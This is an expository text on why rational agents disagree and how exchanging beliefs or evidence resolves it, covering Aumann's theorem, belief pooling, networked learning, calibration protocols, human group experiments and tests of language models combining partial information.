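
### Agents who store beliefs separately

The agents in these models update perfectly. In *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, Loh and Phelan (2019) study agents who take one shortcut, keeping a separate probability for each variable and ignoring how their beliefs about the variables are connected.

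One of their illustrations is a disagreement between two economists over a stimulus package. Growth is sluggish. The Neoclassical economist takes this as proof that stimulus doesn't work, and the Keynesian takes it as proof that the economy was weaker than anyone thought. In a simple version of the model, the economy and the stimulus are each either strong or weak. Every year each of them produces a success or a failure, and the economists see only the number of successes. If a strong factor succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, the signal table is:

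| | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Only the economy strong | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Only the stimulus strong | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Both weak | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The two middle rows are the same, so no amount of data can distinguish those states. Suppose exactly one factor is strong. The Keynesian starts with a probability of 60% that the stimulus is strong and 40% that the economy is, and the Neoclassical starts with the reverse. If both kept track of all four combinations, they would become certain that exactly one factor was strong. But the Keynesian's odds that it was the stimulus would stay at 0.36 to 0.16, or 2.25 to 1, so he would end up giving the stimulus a 69% probability of being the strong factor, while the Neoclassical would give it 31%.

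Now suppose they store only the two separate probabilities. After a year with one success, the Keynesian correctly raises his probability for the stimulus to 63% and lowers the one for the economy to 37%. But he then multiplies them to rebuild the four combinations, as if they were still independent, and his odds in favour of the stimulus come out at 3 to 1. They should still be 2.25 to 1, because the signal was equally probable in both states. Next year he starts from 3 to 1 and repeats the mistake, in effect counting his own prior as new evidence.

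Loh and Phelan prove that in this symmetric case such agents polarise completely. The Keynesian becomes certain that only the stimulus is strong and the Neoclassical that only the economy is, even though they see the same data and could start with beliefs as close as 51% and 49%. If both factors are strong, or both are weak, the agents learn the truth.

If the two factors instead have slightly different success rates, the middle rows differ, and an agent who tracks all the combinations will eventually learn which factor is strong. For some success rates, though, agents who store separate probabilities can still become certain of the wrong answer. An agent can therefore fail to learn a state that is identifiable from the data because of how she stores her beliefs. She can avoid this by keeping the joint probabilities, or by keeping the original data and recomputing from the beginning.

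### A state that keeps changing

These results all assume a fixed state. If the state keeps changing, old observations go out of date, and two agents who make no mistakes may disagree forever.

Suppose the state S is a number that follows a random walk, changing at each step by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Two agents each measure S at every step, with independent errors of variance 2, and cannot see each other's estimates. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2011) analyses a model of this kind in which agents can also see each other's estimates.

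Let V be the variance of an agent's error once it has settled down. Before the next measurement the state moves, which raises the variance to V + 1. The agent then combines this prediction with a measurement of variance 2. When independent estimates are combined in the best way, their precisions, the reciprocals of their variances, add up:

1 / V = 1 / (V + 1) + 1 / 2

This simplifies to V² + V − 2 = 0, whose only positive solution is V = 1. Before each measurement the prediction has variance 2, the same as the measurement, so the agent gives them equal weight:

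new estimate = ½ × old estimate + ½ × new measurement

Now subtract one agent's estimate from the other's. Both measurements contain the same true state, which cancels out and leaves only the two measurement errors:

new gap = ½ × old gap + ½ × (her error − his error)

The difference between the two errors has variance 4. If G is the settled variance of the gap, then

G = ¼ × G + ¼ × 4

so G = 4/3. The estimates therefore differ by about 1.15 in a typical step, which is slightly more than the state itself usually moves. If all the random amounts are normally distributed, the estimates are more than 1 apart about 39% of the time, however long the agents have been watching. With a fixed state, the variance of the gap after n measurements would be 4/n, which shrinks to zero.

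The agents' errors are correlated because both agents are slow to notice the same movement of the state. The covariance of their errors is 1/3, so the variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3, the same result as before.

Initial beliefs don't contribute to this lasting disagreement, because any difference between them halves at every step and falls to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Frongillo and colleagues prove more generally that when agents combine new measurements and old estimates with fixed weights, their errors settle into a pattern that doesn't depend on their initial beliefs.

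Perfect knowledge of the past would not remove the disagreement either. If both agents knew the exact state at the previous step, each would give its new measurement a weight of one third. Their error variance would fall to 2/3 and the variance of the gap between their estimates to 4/9. More accurate measurements reduce the disagreement more than waiting does. If each agent averaged four independent measurements at each step, the noise variance would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the variance of the gap from 1.33 to 0.58.

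Communication doesn't necessarily end the conflict. Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Bayesian Learning of Dynamic States*, study a network of agents who try to track which of several states currently holds, such as which currency is best to buy. Each agent exchanges beliefs with its neighbours once per step. Such a network can agree on the truth when the state is fixed, but a state that changes quickly may change again before news of it reaches distant agents. For a broad class of changing states, Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the agents' beliefs stay within a bounded distance of those of an ideal observer with all the data. In a two-state version with normally distributed signals, each agent settles at a steady error rate that depends on how central it is in the network.

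An agent with many neighbours can average out the noise in their signals, but averaging can't make their information current. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) finds that, in large networks of Bayesian agents, the remaining error comes from past changes in the state rather than from noise in the signals.

When a changing state causes the conflict, the higher estimate switches back and forth between the agents. In the random-walk example, it switches often because the correlation between the present gap in their estimates and a later one halves with every step. If one agent's estimate stays above the other's for dozens of steps, something else is causing the gap, such as a biased sensor or a different model of how the state changes.

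## Exchanging beliefs and evidence

Two agents can often end a disagreement by telling each other what they have already seen. In the burning house, Ben can't learn about the kitchen by watching the attic, but Ann can tell him about it in a few words. Agents can also exchange only their conclusions, which is quicker and sometimes the only option, but each agent then has to infer the evidence behind the other's conclusion.

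### Adding up the evidence

Two agents each see five cells of the black and white field described earlier, with no cells in common. One sees four black cells and is 77% confident that the field is mostly black, while the other sees one black cell and is 23% confident. If they show each other their cells, both can see five black and five white. Independent evidence adds on the log-odds scale, so their log-odds of +1.22 and −1.22 sum to zero, and both agents move to 50%.

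Agents who already agree may also have to change their confidence. If each has seen four black cells out of five, each is 77% confident. But together they have seen eight black cells and two white ones, which should make them 92% confident.

Now suppose that their windows overlap. They share three cells, all black, and each also sees one black cell and one white cell that the other doesn't. Both are again at 77%, and adding their log-odds again gives 92%, but this time the sum counts the shared cells twice. The agents have seen only seven different cells, five black and two white, so the pooled evidence supports 77%. To pool correctly, they have to subtract whatever both of them included:

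pooled log-odds = hers + his − shared evidence − prior log-odds

The prior made no difference here because it was even. If a claim instead has a prior probability of 20%, and each agent has independent evidence that doubles the odds, each arrives at 33%. Adding their log-odds brings them back to 20%, because the sum counts the low prior twice. Counting it once gives 50%.

So two agents who are each 77% confident should move to 92% if their evidence is independent, but stay at 77% if they have both seen the same evidence. The percentages alone don't show which case they are in, so they also need to know where the evidence came from. If the siblings have each read about three rising towns, they should compare the names of the towns before becoming more confident.

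### Aumann's theorem

Agents who exchange only their probabilities can still learn a lot. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves the basic result that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is *common knowledge* when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by sharing them.

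In the proof, a partition of the possible states represents what each person knows. The actual state lies in one of her cells. For all she knows, his cell could be any that overlaps that one, and each of those may overlap other cells of hers. Let M be the set of all states reachable from her starting cell through such overlaps. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds everywhere in M.

M is made up of whole cells of hers. If her posterior for event A is common knowledge, it has the same value, q₁, in each of those cells:

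P(A and cell) = q₁ × P(cell)

Adding this up over all her cells in M gives

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M)

M is also made up of whole cells of his, so the same sum with his posterior, q₂, gives P(A and M) = q₂ × P(M). Both posteriors therefore equal the probability of A given M.

Knowing each other's posteriors isn't enough to make two agents agree, as Aumann shows with an example of four equally likely states. Alice can't tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Bob recognises state 4 but can't tell the other three apart. The event is {1, 4} and the actual state is 1, so Alice gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, and Bob would give 1/3 in either. Bob knows that Alice gives 1/2 in every state. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Alice wouldn't know whether he gives 1/3 or 1. His posterior is therefore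 not common knowledge, and they can go on disagreeing.

Alice and Bob would come to agree if Bob said "1/3" aloud, even though Alice already knows that this is his probability. His statement publicly rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Alice would now give the event a probability of zero. When she says "1/2" instead, Bob can rule out state 3 too, and he raises his probability to 1/2.

The theorem also requires that both people reason by Bayes' rule and that each knows what the other might have observed. Aumann argues that assuming this knowledge does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state can include how each person gets information. The assumption of a common prior is more controversial.

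A single probability also gives little indication of how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people consider every chance of heads for a coin equally likely, and each tosses it in private. Someone who has seen one head gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Suppose one of them has made those four tosses and the other tells her that his probability is 1/3. If he saw a single tail, their pooled tosses give 4/7, or 57%. If he saw one head and three tails, they give 50%. She has to weigh these possibilities and announce a new probability, he has to do the same, and they continue until their probabilities match.

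### One announcement after another

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. An example with nine equally likely states can illustrate the steps. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}, the event is {3, 4} and the actual state is 1.

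| Announcement | States that it publicly rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | He would have said 0 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | She would have said 1 |
| Bob: 1/3 | None | They now agree |

Alice's second "1/3" gave Bob new evidence. If the state had been 4, his "1/2" would have made her certain of the event, so by repeating "1/3" she showed that it wasn't 4. An eavesdropper might think she had simply refused to budge until Bob gave in.

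The exchange has to end because the announcements can rule out only finitely many states. Once neither agent's announcement can rule out any more, both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Reaching agreement can take a long time. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree on the next. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives a conversation in which each agent says "25%" twice and both then move to 75%. Each repetition rules out states in which the speaker would by then have become certain, until only states that favour the event remain.

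More generally, they show that almost any finite list of alternating opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational agents with a common prior, unless one agent claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. The stated opinions alone are therefore poor evidence that either agent is being unreasonable. Judging that also requires knowing what each agent could have seen.

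### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

In the nine-state example, the agents end up with the probability that their pooled evidence supports, but this may not always happen. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits, restated here with coins. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and consider the claim that the coins match. Whatever they see, both give the claim a probability of 50%. They agree from the start, and it is common knowledge that they do, so announcing their probabilities reveals nothing. If they told each other how their coins had landed, they would know whether the coins matched.

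Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, and a small change to the coins shows why. Suppose Bob's coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. Alice then gives a match a probability of 50.1% if she tossed heads and 49.9% if she tossed tails. Her announcement therefore reveals her toss, and Bob becomes certain whether the coins match. But if she rounds to a whole percentage, she says "50%" either way. The result is of limited use to people, who seldom state probabilities to a tenth of a percent or know how to interpret them at that precision.

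Evidence can also disappear when agents pass predictions along a chain. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who each see one measurement and the predictions of a few earlier agents. Each agent passes on only its best linear prediction. A measurement that is useless by itself may be valuable when combined with another, but the agent who sees it has no reason to use it in its prediction.

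For example, suppose one instrument records a signal plus interference, each with variance 1, and another records only the interference. If the agent with the interference record goes first, her best prediction of the signal is zero, so she passes on nothing useful. The next agent has only his noisy reading, and his prediction has an error variance of 1/2. If he goes first instead, he passes on a scaled copy of his reading, and she can then subtract the interference and recover the signal exactly.

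A better order isn't always enough. Bateni and colleagues prove that when there are three or more measurements and each agent hears from only one predecessor, no fixed chain length guarantees perfect aggregation, even if the designer knows the statistics in advance. If each agent hears from two predecessors, a fixed network can always match the best linear prediction from all the measurements, but for d measurements it needs a number of agents proportional to d², with a very large constant.

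### How much talking it takes

If agreement took impossibly long conversations, Aumann's theorem would have little bearing on real disagreements. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, says that he expected to find exactly this and found the opposite. For two agents to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange a number of messages of the order of

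1 / (δε²)

This doesn't depend on how much the agents know. They also don't need to send exact probabilities, since two-bit messages achieve a bound of the same order.

Every large disagreement makes the next estimate more accurate on average. Suppose Alice announces an estimate a, and Bob replies with b, which combines his own evidence with everything he can infer from hers. His expected squared error is then smaller than hers by the average of (b − a)². If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the error falls by at least δε². For a yes-or-no claim, the error starts at no more than 1/4 and can't fall below zero, so such a disagreement can occur at most 1/(4δε²) times, or 250 times if ε and δ are both 0.1.

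Aaronson also discusses how such agents expect each other to react. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a polite rise to 10% or 15%. His own evidence may push him above or below 90%, but she can't predict which. Two people who each expect the other to move by only a few points are not treating each other's opinions as the theorem requires.

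The computation is harder than the communication. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody could tell them apart from the transcript. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With δ and ε both set to 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure isn't practical.

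Short conversations may also end in agreement that doesn't last. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study agents who want to choose a good joint action. In some of their games, the agents immediately agree on which action seems best, although a little more communication would have led them to a much better one. The researchers define *lasting agreement* as the point after which the agreed action never changes. Reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of observations that each agent might have made. Yet an agent can send her observation directly in about log₂ n bits, which is about 20 bits for a million possible observations.

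It makes sense for agents to send their observations when these are short and the other agent can understand them. When the observations are too long to send, Bedaywi and colleagues have the agents send coarse categories chosen to suit the decision. If some short conversation would lead to a good action, their algorithm finds a fairly short one that does nearly as well. The length of the conversation it finds doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, though it can be exponentially longer than the shortest conversation that would work.

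### Networks and lost messages

With more than two agents, Aaronson's bound becomes Nd²/(δε²), where N is the number of agents and d is the largest number of links a message has to cross. But the agents also have to work out who influenced whom. In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) study agents who each receive one independent signal and repeatedly tell their neighbours which of two states they consider more likely.

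In the first round, each neighbour's opinion reveals that neighbour's signal, so the agent only has to add up the log-odds. After that, the opinions are no longer independent. Two neighbours may both have changed their minds because of the same third person, whom the agent can't see, and adding their opinions would count that person's signal twice. To correct for this, the agent has to consider what everyone further away might have seen and said.

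Hązła and colleagues prove that no fast method can work out an agent's correct belief in every network, unless some problems thought to be very hard also have fast solutions. The task is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as planning for a team that communicates freely. Approximating the belief is also hard, because even telling whether it is almost 0 or almost 1 is PSPACE-hard. These results describe the worst case, however. If the signals are normally distributed and agents announce their full beliefs, the calculation takes polynomial time.

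Unreliable messages cause a different problem. In the *coordinated attack* puzzle, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they communicate by messengers the enemy may capture. One general proposes dawn. He won't attack without a confirmation, the other won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge. They also proved, as Fagin and colleagues explain, that where communication isn't guaranteed, it can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been otherwise.

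Strictly speaking, two people who exchange opinions over an unreliable channel never meet the condition of Aumann's theorem. This matters less for belief than for coordinated action. If the agents at 77% and 23% in the five-cell example send each other their numbers and both messages arrive, both will be at 50%, even if neither is sure that the other got the message. If his message is lost but hers arrives, he moves to 50% and she stays at 77%. She can then resolve the disagreement by asking him to send it again, without an endless series of confirmations.

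### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Aumann's agents need a shared prior over every possible state and the ability to calculate with it. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace both requirements with a condition on track records. In their leading example, a doctor and a prediction model consider a new patient each day. They take turns giving a probability until their probabilities are close enough, and later learn the outcome.

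The model is *conversation calibrated* if its probabilities match the outcome's frequency even among cases where the doctor had just said the same thing. For example, the outcome should have occurred on 70% of the days when the doctor said 40% and the model then predicted 70%. The doctor's replies have to meet the same condition.

The argument about squared error requires only this kind of calibration. A calibrated reply has a lower average squared error than the statement it answers, by the average squared difference between them, whether or not anyone has used Bayes' rule. So after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, the doctor and the model come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days. Their final predictions are more accurate than their first ones, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

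They can also exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, stopping when each considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds. When δ and ε are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 for exchanging probabilities. The calibration condition then applies to cases sorted by the two recommendations.

Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any prediction model approximately conversation calibrated, but no algorithm can do this for the doctor. The guarantee applies to long series of cases with known outcomes, and two people arguing about a single question, such as whether a war will break out, have no such record unless they have argued about many similar questions before.

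Agents can agree and be perfectly calibrated yet still miss something, as when both coin tossers say 50%. *Collaborative Prediction* rules out such cases by requiring that whenever a model with both parties' data could beat a constant guess, at least one party can do at least slightly better than that guess with its own data alone. Under this condition, the final predictions are as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class that uses everyone's data. The coins violate the condition because neither toss helps with the prediction unless the other is also known.

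Collina and colleagues also prove that when Bayesians share a prior, the prediction they agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear formula using all the data, whatever that prior is. This holds for the coins too, because the best linear formula for predicting whether two fair tosses match is a constant 50%.

### When a recommendation reveals too little

Exchanging recommendations can lead quickly to agreement, but it may leave most of the evidence unused. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, demonstrate this with a task that they call chained parity. In its three-step version there are three random numbers, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that the answer to a question is "yes" is

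0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

Suppose that b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which makes the correct probability 45%. Alice and Bob take turns, and each says either a probability or only the more likely answer:

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | Yes |
| Bob | 55% | Yes |
| Alice | 45% | Yes |

Alice starts at 70% because the terms with b₂ average out to zero for her. From "70%" Bob learns that b₁ is +1, so he can work out the next term and moves to 55%. He would have said 85% if b₂ were +1, so Alice can infer b₂ from his 55% and work out the last term. But if they exchange only yes-or-no answers, Bob would say "yes" at both 55% and 85%. Alice would learn nothing from his answer, and they would both keep repeating "yes" however long they continued.

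Shi and colleagues prove that this holds for a chain of any length. When agents exchange exact probabilities, each message adds one new piece of evidence until they have recovered all of it, provided that each possible history leads to a different number. If they exchange answers instead, the messages convey only b₁, as long as the first term outweighs the second.

In the three-step version, agents who exchange answers choose the less likely one in a quarter of all cases. Because those cases are close calls, the agents are still right 70% of the time overall, compared with 72.5% if they had full information. A large share of the evidence can therefore go missing without much effect on a yes-or-no decision. The missing evidence would matter more if the agents had to decide how much to stake on the answer.

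Probabilities help only if the listener can interpret them correctly. Suppose Bob defers to Alice and counts her 20 points above 50% a second time, so he says 75% instead of 55%. Alice knows that he should be at either 55% or 85%. Since 75% is closer to 85%, she concludes that b₂ is +1 and moves to 95%, although the correct figure is 45%. But if she had a long record of such conversations, she would see that when she says 70% and Bob replies 75%, the answer is "yes" only 55% of the time. She could then treat his 75% as 55%.

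Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from such records restores the correct probability if it uses both the reply and the statement before it, and if different beliefs do not produce the same biased reply. They tested this on small neural networks that exchanged probabilities about mazes. When they added overconfidence and deference to the messages, performance collapsed. A correction based on both the statement and the reply recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

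### Groups of people

People in groups often have to infer what others know by watching what they do. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) put 415 high school students and 265 undergraduates into networks of 10, 15 or 20 people. In each round, a computer chose red or blue as the true colour, then gave 60% of the members a hint of the right colour and the other 40% a hint of the wrong one. The members knew that most hints were right, so anyone who could see all the hints would have known the true colour.

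Each member of the network saw only the current choices of a few neighbours and could change her own choice at any time. The network had 60 to 90 seconds, depending on its size, to get every member on the right colour at the same moment. Everyone earned 50 cents if it succeeded, so nobody had a reason to mislead anyone.

In networks of 10, the undergraduates succeeded in 82% of rounds and the high school students in 26%. In networks of 15, they succeeded in 70% and 21%, respectively. Undergraduates in networks of 20 succeeded in 45% of rounds when members had more neighbours and the wrong hints were spread evenly, but in only 5% when members had fewer neighbours and the wrong hints were concentrated in one part of the network.

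Wrong hints are hard to overcome when they are concentrated among neighbours, because the people who receive them mostly see each other. Brocas and Carrillo describe a network of 20 in which ten neighbouring members choose red and the other ten choose blue. On each side, eight of the ten see three neighbours who all agree with them, and the other two each see only one neighbour who disagrees. Everyone's local evidence supports keeping their colour, although the network as a whole is evenly split.

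When everyone was on the wrong colour, the undergraduates more often escaped by trying the other one. In networks of 10, everyone was on the wrong colour at some point and then left it in 32% of the undergraduates' rounds, compared with 18% of the high school students' rounds. The undergraduates got stuck on the wrong colour in 1% of rounds, and the high school students in 8%. When the undergraduates in networks of 10 and 15 received a wrong hint, they finished on the right colour 84% of the time, compared with 88% after a correct hint.

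These success rates make wrong beliefs look more common than they were, since a network failed if even one person chose the wrong colour. A member might also pick a colour only to match her neighbours, so her choice did not necessarily reflect her belief. Still, a single person was rarely the cause of failure, and unsuccessful rounds ended with about half the members on the wrong colour.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in groups that can talk freely. In a *hidden profile*, the evidence that everyone has favours one option, while the evidence scattered among individual members favours a better one. Suppose three committee members all know the same three points for candidate Y, and each also knows two points for candidate X that the others don't. If every point changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, each member gives X a 40% chance of being the better candidate, so they all vote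 for Y. Together they know six points for X and three for Y, which gives X a 77% chance.

Adding the members' log-odds would make matters worse, because it would count the three shared points three times and lower the probability for X to 23%. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, with students choosing a candidate for student president. They found that discussion often failed to lead groups to the better candidate, because members tended to talk about what everyone already knew. One remedy is for members to list the points they think only they have, before anyone states a preference.

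### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues also tested whether language models can combine partial views. Two copies of a model had to solve a six-by-six maze. Each had a map with half the cells hidden, but together the maps showed the whole maze. The copies exchanged messages for up to four rounds before each move. The researchers tested GPT-5, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and ran each of 30 mazes ten times.

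Asking the models for probabilities instead of a recommended move left success rates similar or lower for three of them and only slightly higher for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then trained a small correction program on 100 other mazes. It used a model's stated probabilities and the previous message to produce new probabilities that better matched how often each move was right. With the corrected probabilities, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds as they had with the uncorrected ones.

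Part of this gain had little to do with combining evidence. The route ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced a model's answer with even odds on down and right only when the model favoured going up or left. This worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that it also made the exchanged probabilities more informative.

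The researchers also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano share their full responses, including reasoning, and both almost always failed. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the complete map, so the failures probably came from how the models described their halves of the maze or used each other's descriptions. Shi and colleagues suggest that long or noisy messages are hard to use. Sharing evidence helps only if the recipient can combine it with its own, and a long, unfocused description of half a maze may be less useful than four well-calibrated numbers.

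## Tracing a conflict that survives exchange

Suppose two agents have told each other everything they can and still disagree. They can look for the cause by listing every state of the environment they consider possible and crossing out those that their observations exclude. If several states remain, the evidence doesn't settle the question, but the agents should agree on how uncertain it is. If no state remains, something they have accepted is false. Sometimes they can't draw up a common list, because each describes the environment with variables the other ignores.

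### The evidence fits several states

Suppose Ann and Ben's house also has a cellar, which neither can see. The prior probability of a fire is 20% in the kitchen, 20% in the attic and 10% in the cellar, which leaves 50% for no fire. Ann reports that the kitchen isn't burning, and Ben reports the same about the attic. The remaining states are a cellar fire and no fire, so both should put the probability of a fire at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. More talking won't change this, because neither has observed anything that depends on whether the cellar is burning.

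In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves this for any number of agents and messages. Each message can depend only on the sender's observations and the messages before it. So if two states give every agent the same observations, the conversation and its conclusion will be the same in both. Choosing messages at random doesn't help, because the randomness doesn't depend on the state.

Computer scientists call it *aliasing* when different states produce the same observations. By Heng's observation-aliasing theorem, an agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for each observation she might make, at least one action is valid in every state that could have produced it. Ann and Ben can safely leave the house whether or not the cellar is burning, but if the fire brigade asks them whether there is a fire, no answer is sure to be right.

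If k indistinguishable states each require a different answer, the probabilities of giving those answers add up to at most one, so in at least one state the agent is right with probability at most 1/k. A hint of b yes-or-no answers raises this limit to 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With three states, one yes-or-no answer raises the limit from one third to one half, and two are enough to identify the state.

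Heng tested the theorem on GPT-6 Sol, a language model. Each of 40 tasks contained a log of 60 events in which three teams made, undid and restored changes to a shared setting. The model had to name the version in force. Heng ran each task once with the full log and once with the last event hidden. The hidden event could have been any of three operations, each leaving a different version in force, so a guess had a one-third chance of being right.

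| Help given to the model | Tasks solved, last event visible | Tasks solved, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 at each level | 12, 17 and 14 |
| A planner and a verifier working together | 40 | 13 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| A search tool that couldn't show the event | 40 | 13 |
| A search tool that could show the event | 40 | 40 |
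| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

Without the missing fact, no score was significantly above one third. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a small improvement statistically, but the prompt was identical for all three possible answers, so it gave the model no way to do better than chance. The model's stated confidence fell from 100% to between 35% and 45%, close to what the evidence supported.

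A companion study repeated the test with 80 new tasks on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when the prompt named the current version. Without that fact, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku 0 to 6, fewer than the roughly 27 expected from random guessing. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing and named the version in force before it, which was always wrong.

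Two agents could make different assumptions about the same missing evidence and become confident of different answers. Missing evidence alone doesn't explain such a conflict if they have a common prior and have pooled what they saw. If Ann's probability is 17% after hearing both reports and Ben's is 60%, he may have a different prior for cellar fires, distrust her report or have made an arithmetic mistake. They can find out which by comparing their probabilities for each state before and after the reports. If both arrive at 17%, they no longer disagree, but one of them still has to look in the cellar to settle the question.

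The agents should also check that they have shared their observations and not just their conclusions. The coin tossers in the previous section both said 50%, although their two tosses together showed whether the coins matched.

### The agents use different variables

Two analysts disagree about whether a share price will rise. One studies the company's debts and profits, while the other studies charts of past prices. Each can read everything the other has read and still dismiss it as irrelevant. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020) analyses what happens when agents like these exchange beliefs.

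A state in their framework is a list of values, one for each variable in the environment. An agent's *model* is the set of variables that she considers relevant to an event. Her *theory* assigns a probability to the event for every combination of values that those variables can take. Mailath and Samuelson assume that this probability is correct, given only the variables in her model:

theory(values in her model) = P(event | values in her model)

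She may not have observed every variable in her model. Her *interim belief*, which she announces first, is the average of her theory over the values that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities:

interim belief = E[theory | her observations]

She then treats the other agent's announcements as further observations, but uses them only to infer the values of variables in her own model.

In a simple case, two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the event of interest is that both are 1. Agent 1 models and sees only the first bit, and agent 2 only the second. When the first bit is 1, the event happens half the time, so agent 1's theory gives it a probability of 1/2. When the first bit is 0, the event never happens, so her theory gives it a probability of 0. Agent 2's theory assigns the same probabilities based on the second bit.

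| First bit | Second bit | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. Agent 1 announces 1/2 and agent 2 announces 0. Agent 2's announcement reveals the second bit, but agent 1 considers that bit irrelevant and has already seen the first. Agent 1 therefore stays at 1/2 and agent 2 stays at 0, however long they talk.

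If both bits are 1, the agents both say "1/2" and seem to agree, although their pooled evidence makes the event certain. Any average of their beliefs is also 1/2. If both agents had modeled both bits, one exchange would have made them certain, since an agent says "1/2" only after seeing a 1.

Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of disagreement, even though the agents have a common prior. Mailath and Samuelson's online appendices (2019) to *Learning under Diverse World Views* show that if the agents know each other's models, their different final beliefs are common knowledge. Aumann's proof requires each posterior to be the probability of the same event, given everything that agent knows. Here each agent's final belief is the average of a different theory, and those averages can differ. Agents with the same finite model must end up agreeing, whatever each has observed.

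Neither agent's own track record would reveal the problem. When agent 1 says "1/2", the event happens half the time, so she is perfectly calibrated, and so is agent 2. The problem appears only when someone sorts the cases by both forecasts. When both agents say "1/2", the event always happens, and when one says "1/2" and the other "0", it never does.

### How far different models can keep agents apart

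Mailath and Samuelson prove that such agents can disagree forever but can't reach contradictory certainties. A correct theory gives an event a probability of 0 only if it never happens with the values the agent has observed, and 1 only if it always does, so an agent who becomes certain is right. If one agent gives the event a probability of 0 and the other gives it 1, at least one has a wrong theory or a false observation, not just an incomplete model.

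Guaranteed agreement can also be a bad sign. When the variables are independent, two agents will agree in every state only if nothing that one observes and the other ignores makes a difference, or if their announcements fail to reveal some of what they know. The coin tossers' announcements fail in this way. Even if one of them considered only his own coin relevant, both would always say "50%" and learn nothing from each other.

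Averages can also fail outside the two-bit case. Suppose the agents' models have no variables in common, each agent sees everything in her model, and every combination of values is possible. Suppose also that the variables together determine the event, but would not if any were missing. Then for each agent, some values of her variables leave her unsure. Because the models don't overlap, all the agents can receive such values at once. They will then all be unsure of something their pooled evidence settles, and the correct probability of 0 or 1 will lie outside the range of their beliefs.

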